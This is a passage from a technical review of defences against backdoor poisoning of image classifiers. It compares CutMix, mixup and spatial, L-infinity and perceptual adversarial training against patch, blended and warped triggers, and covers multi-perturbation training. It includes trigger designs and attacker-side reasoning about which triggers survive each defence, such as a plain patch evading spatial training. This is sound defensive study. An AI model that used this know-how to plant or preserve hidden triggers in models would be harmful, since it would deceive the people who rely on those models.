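For patches that an attacker computes at test time against a network with no backdoor, the ranking is reversed. Rao and colleagues measured an error of 99.9% after training on patches with random content, practically the same as with no defence, and 45.1% after training on patches with optimised content and location. This attacker tailors the patch to the finished network, so the defender needs to train on the most damaging patches available. A backdoor attacker usually chooses the trigger before training, so patches that resemble it can be more useful than patches that exploit the network's current weaknesses. (Patch training did not reduce clean accuracy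 in these experiments. Test error was 8.8% with optimised patches and 9.7% with ordinary training.)

### Patches from other images amount to CutMix

When Geiping and colleagues paste part of one training image into another, they also mix the two labels. This makes the procedure identical to CutMix, a data augmentation method that other researchers had developed to improve accuracy. Unlike in step 3 above, the image does not fully keep its original label. The procedure also does not search for a worst case. Each step in the search for an optimised patch requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, while copying a rectangle takes almost no computation.

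Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, had already tested CutMix against backdoors. For images xᵢ and xⱼ with labels yᵢ and yⱼ, CutMix produces

x̃ = M ⊙ xᵢ + (1 − M) ⊙ xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The mask M is 0 inside a randomly placed box and 1 elsewhere. λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the sides of the box are √(1 − λ) times those of the image. If λ is 0.75, a 16-by-16 box from a picture of a deer might replace part of a picture of a truck, and the label becomes 75% truck and 25% deer. These boxes are usually much larger than a 4-by-4 trigger.

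Mixup, the other augmentation they tested, mixes the labels in the same way but blends the whole images:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

In *DP-InstaHide*, the extended version of this work, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) placed random 4-by-4 patches on either a tenth or all of the CIFAR-10 training images in one target class and kept their labels. The ASR here is the share of patched test images from one other class that the network assigned to the target class, averaged over 20 runs.

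| Defence | ASR, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy | ASR, whole class patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 48.3% | 92.3% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Activation clustering | 44.0% | 89.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

The two filters do not apply when the attacker has patched the whole class, since no clean images of it remain. The exact rates are uncertain. In the 2020 version, which averaged only four runs, the ASR with CutMix was 23% when a tenth of the class was patched and 36% when all of it was. With Mixup, the corresponding rates were 42% and 100%.

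CutMix improved clean accuracy by about 9 points when the whole class was patched. Without CutMix, the network could recognise the target class in training by the patch alone, so it learned little about what the class looked like and failed on clean test images. With CutMix, the network has to learn the objects as well. By contrast, L-infinity adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

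Borgnia and colleagues explain the gap between the two augmentations by noting that CutMix can cut a trigger apart or remove it, while mixup leaves it attached to the target class. Under mixup's formula, if a patched image has a weight of 0.6, the patch appears at 60% strength and the label is at least 60% target class, so the patch's strength remains a good guide to the label. With CutMix, a full-strength patch can appear with almost any share of the target label, depending on how much of the surrounding image the box replaces.

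The position of the attacker's patch should therefore matter. A box drawn as above covers the centre of the image half the time, but any given corner only one time in eight. A corner trigger usually stays on its original image, although the mixed label still weakens its link with the target class.

CutMix also worked against more sophisticated clean-label attacks. It reduced the success rate of Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack from 65% to 15%, and mixup reduced it to 25%. In a hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned training images do not visibly contain the patch that the attacker uses at test time. The success rate of this attack fell from 60% to 10% with CutMix and to 20% with mixup. Gao and colleagues later compared both augmentations with spatial adversarial training.

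### Other attacks, and networks that already have a backdoor

Most of the L-infinity experiments by Geiping and colleagues concern targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger. The attacker makes small changes to training images so that the network misclassifies one particular, unmodified test image. Borgnia and colleagues tested such an attack, and it succeeded in 90% of runs without a defence, 75% with CutMix, 45% with ordinary mixup and 5% with mixup of four images at a time. The success rate against four-image mixup rose to 55% when the attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation. So the best augmentation against a patch can be a poor choice against faint changes spread over the whole image.

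CutMix and mixup also depend on the poison being present during training. They mix poisoned images with others, so the network trains on the trigger alongside other labels. A defender who repairs an already trained network with clean images has no copies of the trigger to mix in, and must rely on the augmentation to imitate it.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) compares its repair method of the same name with mixup and with cutout, an augmentation that masks part of an image. Cutout with 3-by-3 squares reduced the ASR of a *BadNets* patch from 100% to 28.17%, and mixup reduced it to 68.22%. For a Trojan-attack trigger, the ASR was 50.22% with cutout and 96.20% with mixup. The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when the altered images resemble the trigger.

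Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, used CutMix as a baseline for repairing vision transformers on CIFAR-10. It lowered the attack success rate only from 96.3% to 87.1% for a *BadNets* patch and from 84.7% to 70.6% for *WaNet*'s warping.

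## Four perturbation types tested against patch, blended and warped triggers

Training on patches mainly protects a network against similar patches, and the defender does not know what the trigger looks like. Gao and colleagues tried more general perturbations, training networks on poisoned data with L-infinity, L2, spatial and perceptual perturbations in turn, each at several budgets. L-infinity training removed a blended trigger at a small budget but removed a patch trigger only at a very large one. Spatial training removed the patch at the smallest budget they tried but did not remove the blended trigger at any budget.

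The 2022 version of the work covers all four perturbation types. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues dropped perceptual training but added two triggers, a third dataset, and tests with other poisoning rates and trigger strengths.

### The experiment

Gao and colleagues trained each ResNet-18, a standard convolutional classifier, from scratch for 100 epochs on data containing one kind of trigger. They randomly cropped and flipped the training images, as most people do with CIFAR-10.

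The patch attack on CIFAR-10 stamped a 3-by-3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the training images, all from the target class (5% of that class), and kept their true labels. The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues also poisoned 0.5% of the images, again in a separate network. The blended trigger was a Hello Kitty cartoon with a blend ratio of 0.1. The blended and *WaNet* warp attacks each poisoned 5% of the images and gave them false labels. The journal version adds a Trojan-attack patch and the sine wave (SIN), at 1% each.

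CIFAR-100 divides the same number of training images into 100 classes, so each class is much smaller. Gao and colleagues put the two clean-label patches on 0.3% of all images, which is 30% of the target class. The third dataset consists of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The clean-label patch succeeded on fewer than 20% of its test images, so they switched to false labels, with a 10-by-10 patch in one network and blended noise in another, each on 5% of the images.

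### Results for each trigger

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the four triggers in the 2022 version, with clean accuracy in brackets where Gao and colleagues state it. "Survives" means that training did not reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to a satisfactory level.

| Trigger | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | ASR 100% at 12/255 (about 80%), near 0% at 16/255 (about 70%) | Survives | ASR near 0% at 0.025 (about 85%) | Survives |
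| Label-consistent patch | Survives | Survives | Removed | Survives |
| Blended | ASR near 0% at 4/255 (about 87%) | ASR near 0% at 128/255 | Survives, even at 0.1 | Removed |
| Warping (*WaNet*) | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

"Near 0%" includes rates of a few per cent. In the comparison with random perturbations, the ASR was 3.03% for the patch after spatial training at 0.025, and 4.56% for the blended trigger after L-infinity training at 4/255.

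Against the patch trigger, raising the L-infinity budget increases the ASR up to 12/255, as Weng and colleagues would have predicted, and only then lowers it. The tested budgets stop at 16/255, so the evidence for this fall comes from the very end of the range, where the network misclassifies about three in ten clean images. Spatial training achieves the same ASR with 15 points more accuracy, so a defender would have little reason to choose this setting.

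Spatial training reduced clean accuracy from 94.8% to 84.2% in the run with the 3.03% ASR. L-infinity training at 4/255 caused a smaller drop, from 94.5% to 87.2%, yet the journal version describes the drop from spatial training as slight.

Perceptual and L-infinity training together failed on both patches, and Gao and colleagues concluded that neither kind of perturbation destroys the patch's form. Perceptual and spatial training together removed the blended trigger. Spatial training alone left that trigger with an ASR of about 80%, so the perceptual perturbations must have been mainly responsible for removing it. Perceptual training therefore behaves like L-infinity training on these triggers. Laidlaw and colleagues designed it to protect against kinds of perturbation that the defender had not trained on. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their perceptually trained network classified 32.5%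 of images correctly under the worst of five attacks, including spatial and recolouring ones, against 0.5% for an L-infinity-trained network. This broader protection may not extend to patches because all five attacks make changes that a person would barely notice, while a black-and-white checkerboard is easy to see.

The two triggers that Gao and colleagues added in 2023 follow the same pattern. Spatial training removed the Trojan-attack patch but not the sine wave. L-infinity training at 12/255 reduced the sine wave's ASR to about 0%, with clean accuracy at about 78%. That is three times the budget the cartoon needed, so a defender who had chosen 4/255 to preserve accuracy might not have stopped the sine wave. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, where spatial training worked against patches, and L-infinity and L2 training worked against whole-image triggers.

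The L-infinity results agree with those of Zhao and Wressnegger, who used more poisoned data. In their networks, the ASR of the blended and warping triggers began to fall at a budget of 2/255.

The warping trigger was the weakest, although its inventors designed it to escape human inspectors. Gao and colleagues may have tested a more fragile backdoor than the one in *WaNet*. If they left out the noise-mode images, the networks may have learned faint traces of the interpolation instead of the warp, and almost any perturbation could erase those traces.

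### More poison, larger patches and stronger blends

Spatial training can fail when the attacker poisons many images. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of the checkerboard trigger with both clean and false labels. Spatial budgets of 0.025 and 0.05 were enough against clean labels. Against false labels, the defender needed 0.075 for most poisoning rates, and even that budget failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set.

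The poisoning rate probably matters because it determines how much the network loses by ignoring the trigger. If 0.5% of the images have false labels, a network that ignores the trigger gets at most 0.5% of its training set wrong. At 10%, the penalty is twenty times larger, so even a badly distorted trigger is worth learning. The effect of L-infinity training also depends on the poisoning rate. Zhao and Wressnegger found that a budget of 8/255 suppresses patches when very few images are poisoned but does nothing against them at their usual 10% rate.

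Gao and colleagues reply that an attacker can rarely alter so much data, and they cite an attack that worked with 0.01% of a training set. Their reply is reasonable for data collected from many sources, but less reassuring when a single supplier provides a large part of the data. The 0.01% example also shows only that attackers can succeed with very little poison. They might use more if they knew that it would defeat the defence.

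Patch size mattered less. Spatial training at 0.05 greatly reduced the ASR for checkerboards from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels with false labels. For the blended trigger, L-infinity training at 8/255 almost eliminated the backdoor at blend ratios from 0.05 to 0.15 and greatly reduced its ASR at 0.2.

### Why a small L-infinity budget defeats a blended trigger

The successful budgets are too small to contain the triggers. A cartoon blended at a ratio of 0.1 changes each pixel value by a tenth of the difference between the cartoon and the image. If this difference averages 0.4 on a 0 to 1 scale, the average change is 0.04, or about 10/255, yet training at 4/255 removed the backdoor. The same change has an L2 norm of at least 2.2, more than four times the successful budget of 128/255. Spatial training also cannot create a checkerboard in a picture that has no such pattern. Containment therefore cannot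 explain either success, and Manoj and Blum's argument that a contained trigger forces the network to give one image two labels does not apply.

A simple calculation shows how a perturbation can weaken a trigger that it cannot reproduce. It is only an illustration, because it replaces the network with a linear trigger detector:

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

The sum runs over the pixel values that the trigger changes, and wᵢ is +1 if the trigger raises value i and −1 if it lowers it. Adding the trigger raises the score by the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An L-infinity perturbation with budget ε can push every value the other way by ε, so it cancels this fraction of the increase:

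ε / (average change per value)

With ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, the fraction is 0.0157/0.04 = 39% for the blended trigger. For a patch that changes its pixels by 0.5 on average, it is 0.0157/0.5 = 3%. The size of the patch does not affect this fraction, because a larger patch has more pixels for the perturbation to change but also more for the detector to add up.

Cancelling 39% of a trigger can be enough to remove a backdoor because the search during training also changes the clean images. The search lowers the detector's score for a triggered horse labelled "bird", and it can raise the score by the same amount for a clean horse labelled "horse", because the loss on the clean image rises when it looks more like a triggered one. The difference between triggered and clean images so shrinks by twice 39%, to 22% of its original size. For the patch, 94% of the difference remains.

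The same arithmetic roughly fits the tests with stronger blends. At 8/255 the two shifts add up to 0.063, which is more than the average change of 0.06 at a blend ratio of 0.15, so none of the difference remains. At a ratio of 0.2 the average change is 0.08, and again about 22% remains. Gao and colleagues found that the backdoor almost disappeared at ratios up to 0.15 and was much weaker at 0.2. However, this arithmetic assumes an average pixel difference of 0.4, and a somewhat different value would make the fit worse.

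Zhao and Wressnegger tracked the loss while adversarially training a network on data with a blended trigger. The loss fell steadily on the clean images but stayed high on the poisoned ones. The network never learned the false labels, presumably because the trigger was too unreliable a cue.

The linear detector does not explain two of the results. It predicts that the patch should survive at 16/255, where the perturbation removes only a quarter of the difference, but Gao and colleagues found that the backdoor was gone. It also predicts that L2 training should affect the blended trigger and the patch about equally, since the best L2 perturbation with a budget of 128/255 cancels about 23% of the blended trigger and 19% of the patch. In the experiments, L2 training removed only the blended trigger.

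The calculation leaves out how much clean images vary. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical study of linear classifiers trained on random data, finds that a trigger works best when it lies along a direction in which the clean data vary little. Photographs vary greatly in their broad areas of light and dark, and a cartoon face consists of such areas. They vary much less in how closely a given corner resembles a one-pixel checkerboard. After a perturbation has weakened both triggers by a fifth, the checkerboard could therefore still stand out while the cartoon is lost among ordinary differences between images. This would explain the L2 result, but the theory concerns ordinary training of linear models, and nobody has tested it on these networks.

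### Why spatial training defeats a checkerboard

How much damage a spatial perturbation can do to a small patch depends on how far it moves the pixels. Gao and colleagues define the budget as the largest difference between the parameters of the adversarial transformation and those of the identity transformation, which leaves every pixel in place. They do not convert it to pixels, and there are several ways of doing so:

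| Unit of displacement | Meaning of 0.025 on a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|
| Coordinates from −1 to 1 across the image | 0.4 pixels |
| Fraction of the image's width | 0.8 pixels |
| Pixels | 0.025 pixels |

The first is the most likely, because it is the convention in PyTorch, the library underlying the toolbox that Gao and colleagues used for their L-infinity and L2 attacks. It also fits the limit used by Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*. They built a PyTorch toolbox for spatial attacks and limited shifts to 1.6 pixels on CIFAR-10, which is 0.1 in coordinates from −1 to 1, the top of the range that Gao and colleagues tried. The third convention is less likely, although stadv, another package for spatial attacks, does specify flows in pixels. A shift of a fortieth of a pixel barely alters a picture, and training on such pictures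 would be unlikely to lower accuracy by ten points.

The journal version is also ambiguous about which spatial transformation it uses. Its algorithm uses a flow field, in which every pixel has its own shift. For the random spatial perturbations, however, Gao and colleagues describe changing the parameters of an affine transformation, which rotates, stretches, skews and shifts the whole picture. If each of the six parameters can differ from the identity by up to 0.025, the centre of the image moves by up to 0.4 pixels horizontally and vertically, and a corner by up to 1.2. Both transformations move the patch by a fraction of a pixel or slightly more, so the computer has to interpolate between neighbouring pixels.

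A second calculation, again only an illustration, shows what interpolation does to a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. Suppose that the pixels alternate between 0 and 1, and that a perturbation shifts them sideways by 0.4 of a pixel. Each new value is then 60% of the old pixel and 40% of its neighbour:

- A black pixel becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.
- A white pixel becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

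The contrast has dropped from 1 to 0.2. If the pixels also move up or down by 0.4, the contrast drops to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the checkerboard is practically a grey square. At the edge of a real 3-by-3 patch, the pixels mix with the surrounding photograph instead. In a smooth part of a picture, where neighbouring pixels differ by 0.02, the same sideways shift changes each value by 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, or about 2/255. So a tiny displacement can nearly erase the checkerboard but barely change a cartoon blended over the whole image.

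This agrees with Gao and colleagues' explanation that spatial perturbations easily distort the trigger. The perturbed images they show have badly damaged patches. Jordan and colleagues had already observed that spatial attacks are powerful at high-contrast edges and weak in flat areas.

Distortion is a more plausible explanation for the checkerboard than movement that leaves the trigger's pattern intact. *SFIBA* (2025), which proposes a backdoor attack with several target classes, argues that backdoors with fixed triggers are very sensitive to the trigger's position, and that an invisible trigger stops working if it moves at test time. But random cropping had already moved the patch around in every network that Gao and colleagues trained, and the backdoor still worked in the undefended ones.

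### Would a smooth patch survive?

If spatial training works by blurring fine patterns, an attacker could use a patch that has none, such as a plain white 3-by-3 square on a dark background. A perturbation of 0.4 pixels can mix the outer pixels with the background, but the centre pixel has only white neighbours and stays white. If every outer pixel moves as far outwards as it can, the four at the sides keep 60% of their contrast with the background and the four at the corners keep 36%. The whole patch keeps (1 + 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.36)/9 = 54%. A plain 10-by-10 square keeps 85%, since most of its pixels lie inside. Away from its edges, a checkerboard keeps at most a fifth of its contrast.

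By this reasoning, a plain patch of moderate size should survive spatial training at 0.025. L-infinity training should not remove it either, since it changes each pixel as much as a checkerboard does. Gao and colleagues did not test this. In their single-perturbation experiments on CIFAR-10, *BadNets* patches of every size are checkerboards, so the larger patches do not contain larger plain areas. Their claim that spatial training mitigates patch-based attacks in general goes further than their evidence.

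*Perturb and Recover* (2024), a study of backdoors in the image-and-text model CLIP, replaces the usual random noise in patches and blends with stripes, triangles and text, because these are less likely to resemble the augmentations that defenders use. Its blended triangles have low contrast and sides of 14 pixels, so a shift of half a pixel would change little except their outlines. The same shift would largely erase its blended stripes, which are one pixel wide. Spatial training could therefore be much more effective against one trigger than the other. Geiping and colleagues found a similar difference between a noisy checkerboard and a logo when they trained on random noise.

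A smooth patch may also disadvantage the attacker. If *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* is right that triggers work best along directions in which clean data vary little, a plain white square is a poorer trigger than a checkerboard, because white areas are common in photographs. The attacker might have to enlarge the patch or poison more images. This is unlikely to be a serious obstacle at the poisoning rates in these experiments, since plain yellow squares worked well in *BadNets*.

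### Random perturbations

Random perturbations need no search and take almost no compute, so Gao and colleagues tested whether they would be enough. They used random spatial transformations against the patch trigger and Gaussian noise against the blended trigger. In the table, σ is the size of the random perturbation.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100.00% |
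| Patch | Spatial adversarial, 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Patch | Random spatial, σ = 0.05 | 89.73% | 77.17% |
| Patch | Random spatial, σ = 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Patch | Random spatial, σ = 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Patch | Random spatial, σ = 0.2 | 63.92% | 14.23% |
| Blended | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | L-infinity adversarial, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.05 | 91.70% | 88.82% |
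| Blended | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.15 | 83.28% | 23.38% |
| Blended | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 79.38% | 12.53% |

A fair comparison uses runs with about the same clean accuracy. In those runs, adversarial training left an ASR of 3% for the patch trigger, while random transformations left 45%. For the blended trigger, the figures were 5% and 57%. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues repeated the blended-trigger comparison with noise that moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount. Noise of 16/255 matched the clean accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, but left an ASR of 31%.

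Random spatial transformations became fairly effective at σ = 0.15, where they lowered the ASR to 9.89% but lost about four more points of accuracy than spatial adversarial training. A defender with little computing power might accept this loss. Any displacement by a fraction of a pixel damages a checkerboard trigger, so the random transformations do not have to find it.

The linear detector may explain why noise does so poorly on the blended trigger. An adversarial perturbation pushes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in the direction that lowers the score, so the effects add up. Random noise raises about half of the terms in the score and lowers the rest, so its typical total effect grows only with the square root of the number of values, which is about 55 here. At the same size per pixel, the adversarial perturbation is about 55 times stronger. A real network first processes small neighbourhoods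 of pixels, where noise averages out less, which may be why very heavy noise still helped.

The table's ASR of 100% for the patch without a defence is odd. Weng and colleagues reached only 15.2% with a clean-label patch of the same size, although they poisoned twice as many images. In the main experiment, the patch's ASR also rose with the L-infinity budget, which would be impossible if it had started at 100%. The comparison with random transformations may therefore have used false labels, in which case spatial training at 0.025 was tested against a harder attack than the clean-label one.

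Gao and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of perturbation to recover some accuracy. Their relaxed version of adversarial training uses

x′ = x + βu + (1 − β)v

where u is the adversarial perturbation, v is a random one, and β sets their shares. With β = 0.9, clean accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points and the ASR hardly changed. With β = 0.6, the defence failed in most cases. They observed this for L-infinity perturbations against the blended and warping triggers, and for spatial ones against the two patches.

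### Mixup and CutMix

Gao and colleagues also used the checkerboard patch to compare spatial training against mixup and CutMix, the two augmentations that Borgnia and colleagues had tested. Both augmentations weakened the attack when the labels were clean, but were far from satisfactory when the labels were false.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Borgnia and colleagues used clean labels for their patches. With clean labels, the network can learn from the object instead once CutMix makes the patch less reliable. But if a patched horse is falsely labelled "bird", the patch is the only feature that predicts that label, even after CutMix covers part of the horse with a box from another picture and reduces the label to 60% bird. Spatial training can still work with false labels because it damages the patch itself.

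This gives a defender who does not know how the attacker handles labels a strong reason to prefer spatial training, although CutMix needs less computation and reduces clean accuracy less.

### The conflict with the 2020 results

Gao and colleagues are not quite fair in saying that Weng and colleagues ignored the effect of the perturbation budget and that their findings are therefore incomplete. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues doubled the L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255. Clean accuracy fell from 76.5% to 62.8%, and the ASR of the patch stayed at 100%. On ImageNet, the same change lowered the ASR only from 72.1% to 70.2%.

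The two groups tried the same large budget against a 3-by-3 clean-label patch on CIFAR-10 and got opposite results. The most obvious difference is that Weng and colleagues poisoned half of the target class, while Gao and colleagues poisoned a twentieth. This could be enough to explain the disagreement, because L-infinity training works better against patches when few images carry them. The patch patterns also differed, as did the networks (ResNet-32 in 2020, ResNet-18 in 2022). The return of a low ASR at 16/255 is best regarded as a result for low poisoning rates rather than a general property of large budgets.

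The second conflict concerns whole-image triggers. Gao and colleagues found that L-infinity training removes a blended cartoon, while Weng and colleagues found that it strengthens a watermark, which is also a picture laid over the image. Weng and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, twice what Gao and colleagues needed to remove the cartoon. Both groups poisoned 5% of the images, so the overall poisoning rate cannot explain the conflict.

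The strength of the watermark could explain this result. If the watermark changes pixel values by 0.3 where it appears, the linear detector predicts that a budget of 8/255 leaves about 80% of the difference between triggered and clean images. The watermark would then behave like a large patch. The effect of L-infinity training depends on how much the trigger changes each pixel, and whether the trigger is a patch or covers the whole image is only a rough guide to this.

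The labels could also be responsible. Weng and colleagues kept the true labels on their watermarked images, whereas the images with the cartoon had false ones. When the labels are false, the object in the picture favours the correct class, and a network that ignores a weakened trigger makes only a few errors on the training set. When they are true, the object and the trigger both indicate the target class. Adversarial training makes the object harder to recognise, so whatever is left of the trigger becomes more useful to the network. This fits the claim about correctly labelled images in the NeurIPS meta-review of the 2020 paper.

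Almost all the clear successes of L-infinity training against whole-image triggers involve false labels, including those of Zhao and Wressnegger. The possible exception is the sine wave, which its inventors planted with clean labels. If Gao and colleagues also used clean labels, L-infinity training can remove a clean-label whole-image trigger, but it needed a perturbation bound of 12/255, larger than the one Weng and colleagues used against the watermark.

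Separating the two explanations would require planting the same blended trigger at several strengths, with true labels and with false ones, and training against each version with the same L-infinity budget. Neither group ran this experiment, so a defender can't safely assume that a small L-infinity budget stops every trigger that covers the whole image.

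## Ways to combine perturbation types, and their cost

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, spatial training removed the checkerboard patch, and L-infinity training at a small budget removed the blended cartoon, but neither removed both. A defender who wants to stop both kinds of trigger has to combine perturbation types. Researchers had already developed methods for ordinary adversarial examples that train on the worst of several perturbations, on all of them, on one perturbation that can switch type at every step of the search, or on one perturbation applied on top of another.

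These researchers defended against attackers who alter inputs at test time and do not poison the training set, so their guarantees do not carry over directly to backdoors. Weng and colleagues' networks, for example, resisted PGD but still responded to a patch. A backdoor attacker has to fix the trigger before training, which makes the defender's job easier, but can also plant false labels, which makes it harder. The figures for clean accuracy are more useful here, because a backdoor defender loses clean accuracy too.

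### The worst perturbation or the average

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed the two simplest strategies. Let Aₖ(x) be the most damaging image that the search finds in the k-th of n perturbation sets. The max strategy trains on the worst of these images:

min over θ of Σᵢ maxₖ ℓ(f(Aₖ(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ)

The average strategy trains on all of them:

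min over θ of Σᵢ (1/n) Σₖ ℓ(f(Aₖ(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ)

Suppose that, for a picture of a horse, the search finds an L-infinity perturbation with a loss of 2 and a spatial one with a loss of 3. In this training step, the max strategy updates the weights on the spatially perturbed horse alone, while the average strategy uses both perturbed horses, with a loss of 2.5. Both strategies run every search, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types. The max strategy may be a problem for a backdoor defender, because if spatial perturbations give the higher loss for nearly every image, the network rarely trains on L-infinity ones, which are the ones that remove a blended trigger.

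Tramèr and Boneh tested L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 on CIFAR-10 together with either L1 perturbations, whose budget limits the total size of the pixel changes, or rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives worst-case accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack tested.

| Training | L-infinity and rotation-shift | L-infinity and L1 |
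|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| The second type only | 0.0% | 53.1% |
| Average | 65.2% | 59.4% |
| Max | 65.7% | 61.1% |

Training on only one perturbation type gave little protection against L-infinity and rotation-shift attacks together. Training on both types did far better, but scored about five points below the 71.0% that the L-infinity network achieved against L-infinity attacks alone.

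The networks trained on both types classified every perturbed training image correctly but did much worse on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised images because they could not learn features that are robust to both types. On poisoned data, a network with enough capacity to memorise its training images might also fit the false labels.

### Choosing the type at every step

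The max strategy runs each search separately and compares only the final results. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, let a single search change type along the way. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), keeps one perturbation δ and repeats two operations:

δₚ = Projₚ(δ + vₚ) for each norm p

δ ← the δₚ with the highest loss ℓ(f(x + δₚ; θ), y)

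Here vₚ is the step that raises the loss fastest for a given step size in norm p, and Projₚ moves the result back within that norm's budget. After the last step, the optimizer updates the weights on x + δ, as in ordinary adversarial training.

For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, the gradient of the loss is (4, 3), and the step sizes are 0.1 for L-infinity, 0.1 for L2 and 0.2 for L1. The L-infinity step moves both values by 0.1. The L2 step follows the gradient and moves them by 0.08 and 0.06. The L1 step moves only the first value, which has the larger gradient, by 0.2.

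| Norm | Step | Approximate rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| L2 | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.5 |
| L1 | (0.2, 0) | 0.8 |

MSD keeps the L1 step here and may choose another norm next time. Maini and colleagues compared the strategies against all three norms at once:

| Training | MNIST, worst case | MNIST, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case | CIFAR-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
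| L-infinity only | 3.7% | 99.1% | 15.6% | 83.3% |
| Max | 42.1% | 98.6% | 34.9% | 81.0% |
| Average | 34.9% | 99.1% | 40.6% | 84.6% |
| MSD | 58.4% | 98.3% | 47.0% | 81.1% |

The max method beat the average method on MNIST but lost to it on CIFAR-10, so neither is a safe default. Both were also hard to tune on MNIST. Only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for max gave a worst-case accuracy above 40%, whereas about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. Part of the problem was gradient masking, in which training makes a network's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples without making the network robust. Many of the networks appeared robust under PGD but failed under attacks that do not use gradients.

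All three strategies reached clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 within about two points of L-infinity training alone, so most of the accuracy loss comes from adversarial training itself rather than from the added norms.

At the usual budgets, a perturbation set that includes L1 comes much closer to containing a small patch trigger than one limited to L-infinity or L2. For example, a 3-by-3 patch that changes its 27 colour values by half their range has an L1 size of 13.5, just above the CIFAR-10 budget of 12 in these experiments. MSD cannot include spatial perturbations as it stands, because it requires every type to be a change added to the pixel values, with its own step and projection.

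More recent methods have improved on MSD by only a few percentage points. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mix of several expert networks. Its worst-case accuracy over the same three norms is 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 35.84% for MSD. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) instead reduces computation by sampling one norm for each batch, so each step needs only one search.

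Training on a single norm still leaves large gaps in robustness to other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, and found that their accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst of several norms than under L-infinity attacks alone. L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to the L-infinity-trained models.

### One perturbation on top of another

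With max, average and MSD, every training image stays within a single perturbation set. Composition applies several perturbations in turn:

x′ = Aₙ(… A₂(A₁(x)) …)

Suppose a strip of three pixels has values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The spatial set allows a shift of one pixel to the right, repeating the value at the edge, and the L-infinity bound is 0.1.

| Perturbation | Possible result |
|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 |
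| Shift only | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Shift, then L-infinity | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 |

The last strip is in neither single set. Its middle pixel has changed by 0.5, five times the L-infinity budget, and no shift can produce 0.3 and 0.7. The composed set also contains both single sets, since the search can choose a shift of zero or add no noise. The worst loss over the composed set is therefore at least as high as over either single set, which makes the training problem harder. How well training covers the single sets also depends on the search. If the search always uses both budgets in full, the network is rarely trained on an image that has only been shifted.

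Tramèr and Boneh tested the effect of joint changes by attacking their max-trained networks with a mixture that gave a fraction β of the budget to one type and the remaining 1 − β to the other. With L-infinity and L1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. With L-infinity and rotation-shift, it fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Training on each type separately therefore leaves networks clearly less accurate against mixtures when one type moves pixels and the other changes their values. Full composition is an even stronger attack, because each type gets its whole budget.

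Gao and colleagues' composite adversarial training (CAT) combines perturbations this way, applying a spatial perturbation and then an L-infinity one. The order can matter because moving pixels involves interpolation. If noise adds 0.03 to one pixel and subtracts 0.03 from its neighbour, a later shift of 0.4 pixels reduces the first change to 0.6 × 0.03 − 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.006. Noise added after the shift keeps its full strength.

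Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, composed six perturbations: changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, a rotation, and L-infinity noise. One training step works like this:

1. Choose an order for the six types, either at random or with an algorithm that looks for the most damaging order.
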